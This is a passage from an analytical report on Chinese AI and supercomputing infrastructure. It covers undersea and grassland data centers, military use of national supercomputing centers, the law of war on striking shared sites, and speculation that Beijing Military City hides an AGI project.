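China has also put data centers on the seabed, where seawater carries away the heat. Off the southern island province of Hainan, the developer Highlander plans 100 pods in three phases (Wang and Chen, *Data hubs advance digital economy*, 2025). A module added in February 2025 can hold more than 400 servers (Xinhua, *China launches pioneering underwater intelligent computing cluster in Hainan*, 2025). A second site, off Shanghai, began operating in May 2026 (China Daily, *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center*, 2026). It has a total capacity of 24 megawatts (Lin-gang Special Area, *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing*, 2026) and lies 10 meters down (University of Georgia, *China Opens World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center*, translated article). Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in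 the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* attributes the interest in undersea sites to savings in electricity and fresh water. Ten meters of water may hide a pod from view, but it does not protect the pod as rock cover would. Water carries pressure waves well, and a shell that keeps the sea out will not necessarily withstand an attack. Scientific American also cites a 2024 study which found that sound from underwater speakers could destroy such data centers.

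### Ulanqab's planned gigawatts

Ulanqab is about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing. Envision opened its Galaxy Campus there on August 6, 2026, and described it as the world's largest single AI computing facility. The company told Global Times (2026) that the campus covers 120,000 square meters, can support one million GPUs and has a planned total capacity of 2 gigawatts.

All of these figures describe the campus's capacity. Global Times reported that the campus had begun operating, while China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported only that Envision had completed construction. Neither account gives the number of chips installed or the power in use on opening day.

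The installed number was almost certainly far below a million. Envision puts the campus's computing capacity at at least one million petaflops, or 1,000 exaflops. China's total AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2,185 exaflops, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), so a full campus would have increased the national total by almost half at once. Envision is presumably offering space and power that customers will fill over several years, and its managers have said they want to attract large technology companies using Chinese chips.

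DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, is even further from having a large campus in the city. Bloomberg reported that the company was planning to add about 1 gigawatt there, and DeepSeek had advertised for a data center engineer based in Ulanqab. China Daily's sources confirmed DeepSeek had held talks with local authorities but said the two sides had not committed to a project. For now, DeepSeek rents a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

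Ulanqab has working data centers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, was already running at least one building there in 2023, according to another set of official case studies, *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之二*. More than a dozen companies have projects planned in the city, but some of those may never fill up. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes towns and counties across China competing for data centers, and some experts worry about overbuilding. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to have a 100-billion-yuan computing park by 2030 on an island that is now barren.

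Companies choose Ulanqab for much the same reasons the operators gave for Lianghekou. The climate is cool and dry, land is cheap, and wind and solar farms generate 67 percent of the area's electricity. Unlike Guizhou, Ulanqab is also close enough to Beijing to serve users there quickly. Tian Feng, a former head of the AI company SenseTime's research institute, told Global Times that Envision would need its own wind farms and transmission lines to train across a million GPUs at once. At that scale, the power system matters more than a cold site, and open grassland leaves plenty of room to expand the power system.

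### Comparing tunnels with surface campuses

The ratio of 1,400 to one comes from dividing Envision's planned 2 gigawatts by Lianghekou's 1.4 megawatts. It compares a plan with a working load, so it overstates the current difference between the two sites. Huawei's Horinger campus is a better comparison because it already operates, and its estimated 170 megawatts for computers is over a hundred times Lianghekou's total load.

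| Site | Placement | Power | Multiple of Lianghekou | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lianghekou | Tunnels | 1.4 MW | 1 | Operating |
| Tencent's tunnels, Guizhou | Tunnels | 15–25 MW, estimated server load when full | 11–18 | Operating |
| Three Gorges, first phase | Apparently surface | 23 MW on average | 16 | Completed |
| Shanghai undersea center | Seabed | 24 MW | 17 | Operating |
| Huawei Horinger | Surface | 170 MW for computers, estimated | About 120 | Operating |
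| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | Presumably surface | 1,000 MW | About 700 | Reported plan, no commitment |
| Envision, Ulanqab | Surface | 2,000 MW | About 1,400 | Open, but load in use unpublished |

These two sites are close to opposite extremes and cannot represent the country, so national totals give a better idea of what the tunnels contribute. At the end of 2025 China had 1,590 exaflops of 16-bit AI computing capacity, equivalent to roughly 1.6 million H100s, according to National Data Administration figures reported by 杨 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二；国产GPU首次全栈支撑世界模型原生训练*. The same figures include 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips each, while Lianghekou has only a fifth of that minimum.

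If the June 2026 total of 2,185 exaflops also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, Lianghekou's upper limit of 2 exaflops is less than a thousandth of China's capacity. A single new data center in Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, opened with 15 exaflops, according to Chen. Even if Tencent fully converted its tunnels to AI hardware, they would probably provide less than 1 percent of the June total. Known tunnels' share of national capacity will probably shrink, because the government wants 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 and the largest announced projects are above ground.

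These totals cover capacity that companies and local governments have reported. They might omit a secret military facility, so they don't rule out a large AI cluster underground in China. They do indicate how big such a cluster would have to be to matter. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would equal about 5 percent of China's reported capacity in June 2026. It would need roughly 150 megawatts before cooling, over a hundred times as much power as Lianghekou.

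## National supercomputing centers and their military users

China's military and its contractors can run large computations at the national supercomputing centers, so they do not need a secret facility for this. These state-designated centers serve research, industry and government users. Between 2015 and 2021 the US government put seven of them on an export blacklist, citing nuclear weapons work and other military activity. In 2026 a hacker offered to sell what may be records of such work from the Tianjin center.

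### How the centers share their machines

China's first national supercomputing center opened in Tianjin in 2009. Others followed in major cities including Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu, according to Yee's April 2026 CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the Tianjin project. The city's Binhai New Area, a development zone, built the center with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). These details come from Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, an aviation blog article that cites the center's website.

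The national supercomputing center in Guangzhou is at Sun Yat-sen University, and Tsinghua University has managed the one in Wuxi, near Shanghai.

Users of a shared supercomputer normally log in remotely and submit a job, which scheduling software assigns to a group of processors when enough are free. The Tianjin center says it completes more than 20,000 jobs a day. A weather forecast and a missile simulation could therefore run side by side in the same hall, or one after the other on the same processors. The center claims to have served nearly 10,000 institutions in fields such as gene technology, climate prediction, new materials and aerospace. Yee reports more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies.

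Customers save money by sharing a supercomputer. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told Yee that most of the center's customers would have little reason to maintain their own. This presumably applies to many defense contractors, since software that models airflow around an airliner can also model it around a missile. Nuclear weapons designers also rely on simulation, because China stopped test explosions in 1996. In the U.S. Department of Commerce press release *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to many modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones.

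### The machines in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Wuxi

The centers' best-known machines are Tianhe-1A in Tianjin, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou and Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. Each ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer at some point between 2010 and 2018.

Military institutions helped build all three. NUDT produced both Tianhe machines. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi designed TaihuLight's main processors, according to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019). A PLA research institute owns the Jiangnan Institute, whose mission is to support China's military modernization, according to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs that blacklist.

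NUDT has probably run some of its own work on the machines it designed, but the fact that a military institution built them does not prove military use. The evidence of such use is most detailed for Tianjin, because of the alleged leak. The US government has alleged that both Tianhe machines were used in nuclear weapons work, while its accusation against the Wuxi center is much less specific.

### The US blacklistings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

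The Entity List names foreign organizations that cannot receive certain US exports without a license. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. To add an organization, it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

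The Bureau of Industry and Security added the first three centers and NUDT to the Entity List in February 2015. Its stated reason, in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), was that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The bureau did not say which center did this work or for whom. It said it would review license applications case by case, which left some room for trade.

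In June 2019 the bureau added five companies and institutes behind the machines to the list, but no national centers. It adopted a presumption that it would deny licenses for these five. It reported that the computer maker Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military uses and users of its computers. The bureau listed Sugon's chip affiliate Higon and two related companies because the committee thought their ownership links created a significant risk. The bureau also added four addresses to NUDT's entry after finding that the university had bought equipment under another name.

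In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed four more centers and three chip suppliers, again with a presumption of denial. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven: they bought American goods for work that helps Chinese military actors, the modernization of the armed forces "and/or" programs to build weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", it is unclear whether the Wuxi center, for example, is accused of nuclear work, helping an army unit with ordinary work, or both.

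| Year | National centers added | Others added in China | Stated military activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Changsha, Guangzhou, Tianjin | NUDT | Tianhe machines believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities |
| 2019 | None | Sugon, Higon and two affiliates; Jiangnan Institute | Sugon: military uses and users. Jiangnan Institute: military modernization. Higon and affiliates: risk through ownership |
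| 2021 | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi, Zhengzhou | Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics, Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Support for military actors, modernization and/or WMD programs |

These are considered judgments by officials who may have had access to intelligence, so they deserve some weight. But the bureau did not publish its evidence, and the export-control standard lets officials act on a risk before anything has happened. The 2015 accusation also concerns machines that are now more than ten years old.

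### The alleged Tianjin leak

On February 6, 2026, an account called FlamingChina used the messaging service Telegram to post sample files from an alleged leak. The seller claimed to have more than 10 petabytes of data from the Tianjin center, including work by the military aircraft manufacturer Aviation Industry Corporation of China, the airliner manufacturer COMAC, and NUDT.

In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, a post on the blog NetAskari, a cybersecurity researcher examined the samples. The samples included a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition, with an official marking that classified it for ten years. They also included computer models of an aircraft carrier, several bunkers and a HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan has bought. Another folder seemed to concern aircraft design and referred to an American stealth drone. If the files are genuine, Chinese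 weapons engineers used a shared civilian center to study how to destroy buried structures.

Several specialists, including NetAskari, think the samples are genuine. Cary told CNN that the files were exactly what he would expect from the center. However, Yee reports that CNN could not verify where the data came from. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* reports that other security researchers are skeptical.

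The claim about how much data was taken is much weaker than the claim about what it contained. The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of 10 petabytes, and NetAskari could not tell whether the seller had the rest. The asking price also varied widely, from about $320 in one early listing to hundreds of thousands of dollars in CNN's account. Fliegerfaust points out that nobody has published technical evidence that so much data left the site. When the blog checked on April 10, the center had posted no notice of a breach, and no Chinese authority had confirmed or denied one.

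A few authentic weapons files would be enough to show that defense customers ran simulations at the Tianjin center, whatever the volume of the leak. Forging such files would take considerable expertise, and their contents are consistent with NUDT's role and the earlier US accusation. Defense customers therefore probably use the center, though the leak cannot show how much of its work is military.

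### The count of 88 organizations

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, reports that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in China's AI data center buildout, or about 10 percent, had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under US restrictions. Strider is an American company that sells intelligence on foreign business networks. The Special Competitive Studies Project is a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

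Strider first searched Chinese-language sources for data centers called "intelligent computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" that ran machine learning or similar work, belonged to a Chinese organization and had been announced before March 2025. It found 207 sites, of which 106 were completed or operating. Strider then identified 318 owners, operators and suppliers of AI technology, made up of 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes.

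The figure of 856 comes from adding the companies' direct parents, of which Strider found 602. The two groups add up to 920, so some parents were presumably already on the first list. Strider then screened the combined list for three kinds of tie:

| Type of tie | Organizations | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 59 | Includes registered suppliers to the PLA and firms the US government calls "Chinese military companies" |
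| Defense industry | 53 | Includes buying from or selling to state-owned arms groups |
| Restricted entities | 29 | Ownership, supplier or customer links to organizations on US restriction lists |

The categories add up to 141 because an organization can have more than one kind of tie. They are also broad. A registered PLA supplier might sell the military anything from battlefield software to office networking. By Strider's description of the third category, a company could qualify by doing business with a blacklisted firm, even if it sold nothing to the military.

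Strider and SCSP counted organizations rather than buildings. They do not report how many of the 207 data centers have a link to one of the 88 organizations, or how many of the 88 are parent companies with no direct role in a site. In 2025, China Telecom published research with NUDT on deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, but that does not make the sites it helped build military facilities. Its Sichuan branch, for example, helped build the Lianghekou tunnel center, which has no reported military user.

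According to Strider, Beijing Sinnet Technology is a registered PLA supplier and helped build the infrastructure of the Changsha supercomputing center. Its cloud business also uses an American provider's services, hosted in China. These connections do not show which of its customers use a particular building.

The report defines research ties just as broadly. Strider found that 25 of the 318 direct participants had worked on AI with PLA-affiliated institutes since 2017, but it describes Tsinghua and Zhejiang, both large civilian universities, as PLA-affiliated. Eighteen of the direct participants had collaborated both with such institutes and with organizations in Japan or the English-speaking Five Eyes countries.

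Strider also screened more than 2,000 companies that had registered AI software with China's internet regulator and found that 208, again about 10 percent, had ties of the same three kinds. The ties therefore seem about as common among Chinese AI software companies as among organizations that build data centers, which makes them a poor way to identify military computing sites.

The count could also understate the military's reach. It would omit secret contracts, and 10 percent of the organizations could operate far more than 10 percent of the computing capacity if they include the largest telecom and cloud companies. Strider offers its sources only on request, so readers cannot easily check either possibility.

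Strider's strongest site-specific evidence concerns the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022 for general AI work and advertises "smart military" services, such as drone development and image analysis for combat. The advertising shows that the operator wants military customers, but Strider does not describe a contract or a record of completed jobs that would show it has any.

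### Ordinary buildings, with one possible exception

The addresses in the US notices are in ordinary urban settings, such as a university campus and high-technology zones. The centers are surface sites in the middle of large cities, and their locations and purpose are publicly known. However, the addresses do not show how the buildings were constructed, and it remains unclear whether the Guangzhou and Wuxi centers have reinforced rooms or basements.

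The Tianjin center has one reported hardened space. According to the blog Fliegerfaust, the center's website mentions an "underground civil-defence data centre". This could be a basement built to the civil air-defense standard, which is common in Chinese urban buildings and would offer some protection from blast, or it could be something stronger. The blog does not give the space's resistance grade, depth or size, or say whether it holds the Tianhe machines or only backup equipment.

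Even if the description is accurate, it applies to only one part of the center. As with Tencent's tunnels, the label alone does not show how strong that part is.

### Whether frontier models train there

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, need a different kind of computer from the ones that made these centers famous. Scientific simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps small rounding errors from building up. AI training works with much less precise numbers, and modern AI chips get most of their speed from number formats of 16 bits or fewer.

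TaihuLight has a peak speed of about 125 petaflops. Even if it could use all of that speed for AI, it would match only about 125 H100s, at roughly 1 petaflop each. Tianhe-2, after an upgrade, peaks at about 100 petaflops, and Tianhe-1A at less than 5. Together the three machines would equal fewer than 250 H100s, while Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 16,000.

Newer Chinese supercomputers are better suited to AI. In 2022 a team that included Tsinghua researchers reported on BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on an entire next-generation Sunway machine. It ran models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, at just over 1 exaflop. Meta's Llama 3 cluster sustained about six times that speed. The BaGuaLu team also had to tailor its software to the Sunway processors, work that developers using standard GPUs can largely avoid.

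The Tianjin center offers AI services and supports TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common software frameworks for building models. Its website also lists Caffe and MXNet, which developers have largely abandoned, so the description is probably several years old. It gives little idea of what the center has installed since 2024.

New hardware could quickly increase the centers' AI computing. TaihuLight draws about 15 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, which would provide 80 times TaihuLight's AI computing. If all seven blacklisted centers converted this way, they would have about 70,000 H100s, equal to roughly 3 percent of China's reported AI capacity in June 2026. Huawei's Horinger campus alone already has more. A center could add more chips with a larger power supply, but that would amount to building a new AI data center, which could be done more cheaply outside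 a major city.

Shared access is another obstacle, because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A public center that hosted one would have to turn away many other users or set aside a separate cluster. Large developers have good reason to prefer machines they control, where they can run their own fault-handling software, as ByteDance does.

Zhengzhou has both a blacklisted national center and the 100,000-chip Sugon 8000 AI cluster, and Sugon is also on the Entity List. But this does not mean that the two facilities share a site, or that the national center's military customers use the new cluster.

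It is therefore very unlikely that anyone trains frontier models on the older supercomputers. Training is possible on the AI hardware that the centers have added since 2024, particularly for specialized scientific or military models, which can be useful at a much smaller scale.

### When a shared center is a lawful target

The law of war has no separate category for "dual-use" sites. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object is either a military objective or a civilian object. China is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it uses a similar definition of a military objective.

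An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A center processing intelligence for a current campaign would probably meet both conditions. A center simulating a weapon due to enter service in ten years is plainly doing military work, but commanders could hardly expect the same advantage from destroying it.

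Lawyers disagree about how close an object's connection to fighting must be. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war as targets, which many other governments and scholars consider too broad. Under the American view, a supercomputer that supports arms production would be easier to classify as a target. A commercial AI training cluster is a more doubtful target. "Purpose" in the treaty means an intended future use, so an attacker would need evidence that the finished model was intended for military use, beyond a fear that it will be used that way.

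Inclusion on the Entity List is weak evidence that a company's computers contribute to military action, because US officials may blacklist a company over a risk its owner creates, as they did with Higon. The organizational ties that Strider reports are weaker evidence still. To strike a particular facility, commanders would need recent information about what it does.

A center that meets both tests loses its civilian status even if civilians also use it. The next rule, proportionality, still prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a method or time of day that puts fewer civilians at risk.

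For a center on a university campus, the people at risk include students and nearby residents as well as the center's staff. The loss of computing services is harder to weigh. If a weather service can no longer issue storm warnings, people may die, and many lawyers would include such deaths in the legal calculation if they were foreseeable. Delayed research and lost income count for much less, even when they affect thousands of institutions.

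NATO faced a related problem in 1999, when it bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed at least ten civilians. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal considered the attack acceptable insofar as it aimed to disrupt a military communications network, but was more doubtful that stopping propaganda could justify it. The station was soon broadcasting again, and the attack remains controversial. An attack on a shared computing center could also cause only a brief disruption if the military users moved their work to another machine within days.

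These rules apply once an armed conflict exists. Before using force to stop a rival's AI project in peacetime, a state would have to justify it under the United Nations Charter, which allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. If the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as part of MAIM took the form of a missile strike, it would be hard to fit into either exception, even with a military customer in the building.

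Sharing a center with civilian users is therefore an unreliable way for a government to protect its computing. Civilians in and around the center make an attack politically damaging for the attacker, but they do not physically protect the building. The military work also gives an attacker a legal argument that it would lack against a purely civilian site, and Iran linked its 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf to alleged military use. Under the treaty, defenders must also keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible, although an attacker must still respect proportionality if they do not.

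If the United States struck a supercomputing center that it had publicly linked to nuclear explosive activities, Chinese leaders might see the strike as the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces. Losing a simulation computer would not disable any deployed warhead, but the leaders would have to judge American intentions quickly and with incomplete information. An attack meant only to slow an AI project could then provoke a much larger response than the loss of the computers would justify.

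## Beijing Military City and the policy of burying strategic assets

China's national supercomputing centers are in large cities, where Mao Zedong thought strategic industry was most exposed. In 1964 he started a program to move industry inland, and planners put some of the most sensitive plants inside mountains. Chinese engineers are again recommending underground sites for strategic facilities. The military appears to be building a very large complex with underground rooms southwest of Beijing, and one American analyst has suggested that it could hide an AI project.

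### The Third Front

In 1964, Mao had reason to fear war with both the United States, which was expanding its involvement in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union, whose alliance with China had collapsed. Most Chinese heavy industry was in the northeast or near the coast, within reach of bombers from either country. Mao's planners divided China into three zones, or fronts, with the coast as the first and the mountainous interior as the third. The program to build a reserve industrial base in the interior became known as the Third Front.

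The siting rule required plants to be close to mountains, spread out and hidden, and the most sensitive ones had to go into caves. Dispersal limited what an enemy could destroy in one raid, and the narrow valleys gave some concealment, but only the cave plants had rock cover.

The program took about two-fifths of China's state investment in construction between 1964 and 1980, a little over 200 billion yuan. The government had to build railways, roads and power lines to reach the sites, and remote factories needed their own housing, schools and hospitals. Separating the workshops also made the factories expensive to run. The plants of the Second Automobile Works, in the hills of Hubei, were spread over about 30 kilometers.

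Some cave projects never produced anything. The army began excavating a plutonium plant called 816 near Chongqing in 1967, but the government canceled it in 1984, and the tunnels are now a tourist attraction. Modern tunnelers would work much faster, as Tencent's contractors did in Guizhou, though they dug far smaller tunnels.

After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao Island in 1969, the digging spread to the cities. Mao told the whole population to "dig tunnels deep" and store food, according to *Chinese Civil Defense Construction*, a GlobalSecurity.org reference page. It also quotes Xu Xiangqian, the defense minister, who in 1978 still wanted a "strategic rear" that could fight a war independently.

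By then the case for the Third Front was weakening. President Nixon's visit in 1972 had made war with the United States less likely, and China had begun buying foreign industrial equipment, much of it for coastal sites. Deng Xiaoping's reforms after 1978 favored the coast, where factories were close to ports and customers. In 1983 the government set up an office to decide which Third Front plants to keep and which to close, merge or move to cities.

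A training cluster could not follow the Third Front's rule of dispersing production across sites. Trucks can carry parts such as axles between factories in different valleys, but a cluster's GPUs need to be close together. Planners could still disperse a country's computing among several clusters, each at a single site.

### The strategic hinterland

The idea of a protected interior returned to national policy in December 2023, when the Communist Party's annual economic meeting called for a "national strategic hinterland", meaning inland regions that would sustain the country in a crisis or war. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for both the hinterland and backups of key industries.

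The policy has economic and military aims. *Functional Positioning and Reinforcement of the National Strategic Hinterland* (Sun and Xing, 2026) describes the hinterland as a space for coordinating development and security, and links it to China's existing land-use zoning system. Xiaoke Qi emphasized its wartime role in a June 2025 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center. According to Asia Times, Qi names Sichuan, Tibet and Xinjiang as possible hinterland regions and says the mountains around the Sichuan Basin could hinder air strikes, missile attacks, surveillance and invasion.

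Sichuan's distance from the coast probably protects it better than its mountains, which would not stop a ballistic missile. The policy provides remoteness but does not require hardening.

Sichuan and Guizhou, which have the Lianghekou and Tencent tunnels, were both Third Front provinces, but the government's stated reasons for putting data centers in the west are mostly economic. Besides Guizhou's climate and power supply, The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* mentions the development of neglected rural areas. Three of the eight national computing hubs are also in the Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong regions, which would be strange choices if the main aim were to move computers out of danger.

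Planners could value the security benefit without saying so publicly, and "backups for key industries" could reasonably include computing. But they could get most of that benefit by building copies of important systems in several inland provinces, which is cheaper than tunneling.

### The 2026 proposal for underground infrastructure

In February 2026 a group of engineers proposed going further by putting strategic facilities in western China underground. Their article, *Suggestions on development and industry layout of special underground space in Western China*, appeared in an issue of the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences devoted to underground space. The issue also included articles on the underground economy, the resilience of megacities and urban construction in the Yangtze River Delta.

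The lead author is Zhang Shishu, chief technical expert at Power Construction Corporation of China (PowerChina), a state-owned builder of dams and other energy projects. He and his co-authors recommend that major national projects put essential facilities underground, to protect them from attack and make them less visible. They also want "concealed strategic tunnels with backup systems", according to the South China Morning Post's report on the article, *China urged to build underground great wall of defence in crisis-hit world*. Large central storage hubs would supply smaller regional depots and border facilities, particularly in Tibet and Xinjiang.

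The planned contents are mainly oil, natural gas and rare metals. The article's abstract divides the proposed sites into those that support national strategy and those that support energy supply. It mentions energy storage, material storage and strategic repositories. Neither the abstract nor the keywords mention data centers, and none of the 20 references is about computing. Most are about hydropower caverns, underground fuel storage or compressed-air energy storage.

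An oil cavern also needs little electricity and few staff once it is full, while a training cluster needs constant power, cooling and repairs. The proposal would therefore be weak evidence of plans for underground computing even if the government had adopted it.

Nothing indicates that the government has adopted these ideas as policy. The article presents them as "suggestions", and its abstract ends with policy advice. A companion article on the largest cities recommends making underground critical infrastructure part of national strategy and starting with pilot projects, which suggests that the government had not already decided to do so. The article may influence policy, because officials probably read the bulletin in which it appeared, published by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the engineers recommending the work are employed by PowerChina, which would be a natural contractor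 for it.

Asia Times reports that advances in drilling and geological monitoring have made projects 3,000 meters underground technically feasible, but it lists complex geology, fragile ecosystems and fragmented laws as obstacles. A month before his proposal appeared, Zhang Shishu was more cautious about the engineering. He and his colleague Zhao Xiaoping warned in *水利水电深部地下工程* (2026) that existing design methods do not suit very deep hydropower works and that engineers do not understand well enough how the surrounding rock fails. Drilling a narrow hole to 3,000 meters is also far easier than keeping a large hall open at that depth.

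Chinese engineers who write about underground data centers give different reasons for building them. Bai and colleagues want government support for the sector, and their slogan, "green-safe-smart", includes safety as an aim. But they ask planners to assess a site's geology, energy supply and disaster risk, and they don't mention bombs or hiding from satellites in their abstract.

### Chinese reactions to the strike on Iran

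In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the deeply buried plant at Fordow. China's Foreign Ministry condemned the attack. John Van Oudenaren examined the wider Chinese reaction in a February 2026 report for CASI, which Asia Times summarizes. He found that state media and analysts were uneasy because the operation had shown that American forces could reach hardened underground targets from far away without being detected.

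Public commentary may not reflect what military planners think. State media may stress an American threat to justify spending or criticize Washington, and analysts who write for the public may not know what the armed forces have concluded. Planners who share the unease might dig deeper if they worry most about the bombs, or spend the money on radar and air defense if they worry more that the bombers arrived undetected.

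Asia Times opens its article by presenting China's interest in deeper burial as a response to the strike. That fits the timing of the PowerChina proposal, though the proposal also came at a time of general rivalry with the United States. The strike cannot explain the start of the strategic hinterland policy, which was already a year and a half old, or the start of work on Beijing Military City, which was visible from space five months earlier.

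### What imagery shows at Beijing Military City

Outside analysts use the name "Beijing Military City" for a construction project southwest of the capital. The Financial Times brought it to wide attention in January 2025. Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* summarizes the newspaper's findings. Planet Labs satellite images show a site of about 6 square kilometers with more than 100 cranes, and excavations that military experts suspect will hold bunkers.

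Reporters also visited the area and found a checkpoint, closed hiking trails and signs against drones and photography, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. They saw no soldiers, and guards refused to discuss the project. They also didn't find the showrooms that Chinese property developers usually put up, as AsiaNews (2025) notes, and the rapid construction was unusual during a property slump.

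This suggests a sensitive government project, very probably military. The evidence for what is underground is less certain. According to Taiwan News, Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, saw "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways" but said a fuller assessment would need more information. An excavation seen from above could become a bunker, a parking garage or an ordinary basement.

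The claim that the site will shelter China's leaders comes mostly from former American officials. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in the online forum thread *Beijing Military City*, one former intelligence official judged from the site's size and "partially buried characteristics" that it would replace the Cold War command center in Beijing's Western Hills. The official added that Chinese leaders "may judge" the new site safer from bunker-busting bombs and even nuclear weapons. Dennis Wilder, who once led the CIA's analysis of China, told the newspaper that, "if confirmed", an advanced command bunker would show that China intends to build a nuclear warfighting capability.

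Later coverage dropped some of this caution. Straight Arrow News describes cranes building underground facilities connected by tunnels and omits Babiarz's qualifier "possible". Asia Times, summarizing a 2025 article by Cindy Hurst for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, refers to a 6-square-kilometer underground facility. The whole construction site covers that area, and no published image shows excavation across all of it.

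The comparison with the Pentagon is also misleading. The Pentagon has about 0.6 square kilometers of floor space, so "ten times bigger" seems to compare the Beijing site's land area with the Pentagon's floor area. The finished complex could have more or less floor space than the Pentagon, depending on how densely its builders fill the land.

Other analysts doubt that the site is mainly a bunker. According to Asia Times, Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, said the project was larger than a military school and looked more like an administrative facility. Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China’s Military Ambitions* reports that some experts question whether the ground suits bunkers and that others suggest a training base. These readings are compatible, since a military headquarters could combine offices, housing and a protected command post. The Chinese government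 has not explained the project.

The complex probably includes a protected command post, given the former officials' judgment and China's long history of building such posts. The post's depth, size and equipment are not publicly known.

### Command posts 700 meters down

Several accounts of Chinese bunkers mention a depth of 700 meters. The figure comes from a December 2024 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies by James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy. According to Asia Times, Acton wrote that some of the command posts that shelter national leaders are that deep, and that even nuclear weapons designed to penetrate the ground would have difficulty destroying them at that depth. Most of the command complexes in the National Research Council's study are much shallower.

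Asia Times adds that Acton's example is "most likely Beijing Military City". This seems to be the magazine's own identification, and the dates make it doubtful. Acton's article came out a month before the press reports on the complex, and the site was still full of cranes in January 2025. A command post that already sheltered leaders in 2024 was probably somewhere else, perhaps in the older Western Hills complex. The 700-meter figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the depth at Beijing Military City.

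A command post at 700 meters would also not show that China could build a large training cluster at that depth. The cluster would need far more space, power and cooling than a command post, which only has to house a limited number of people and their communications equipment.

### Webster's hypothesis

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests in his personal newsletter that China could use the complex to conceal a data center campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, he accepts that the site is probably a hardened command center, but argues that this may not be its only role, or even its main one.

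Webster argues that a wartime headquarters provides cover because it gives the government an obvious reason for guards, closed roads and underground construction. The site also has plenty of land and room to expand. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat from satellites. He also argues that separating GPUs by long distances slows training, so a government with a covert AGI program would want one enormous campus instead of several smaller ones.

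He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. His review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site. He adds that a government running such a program would try to conceal any evidence.

The most convincing argument is that the site would be useful cover for a data center. Military secrecy could hide the purpose of a building that satellites can see, and a command center already needs some computers, cables and backup power. But many other large military bases in China would also be useful cover.

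The argument from size is weaker because it compares the complex's land area with a data center's floor space. Webster says the complex, at about 1,500 acres, is far bigger than Meta's planned 92-acre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres equals the 4 million square feet of floor space in Meta's original plan, which covered about 2,250 acres of land, more than the Beijing site. The Beijing site still has ample room for a data center, but so do Ulanqab's grasslands, where land and power are cheaper.

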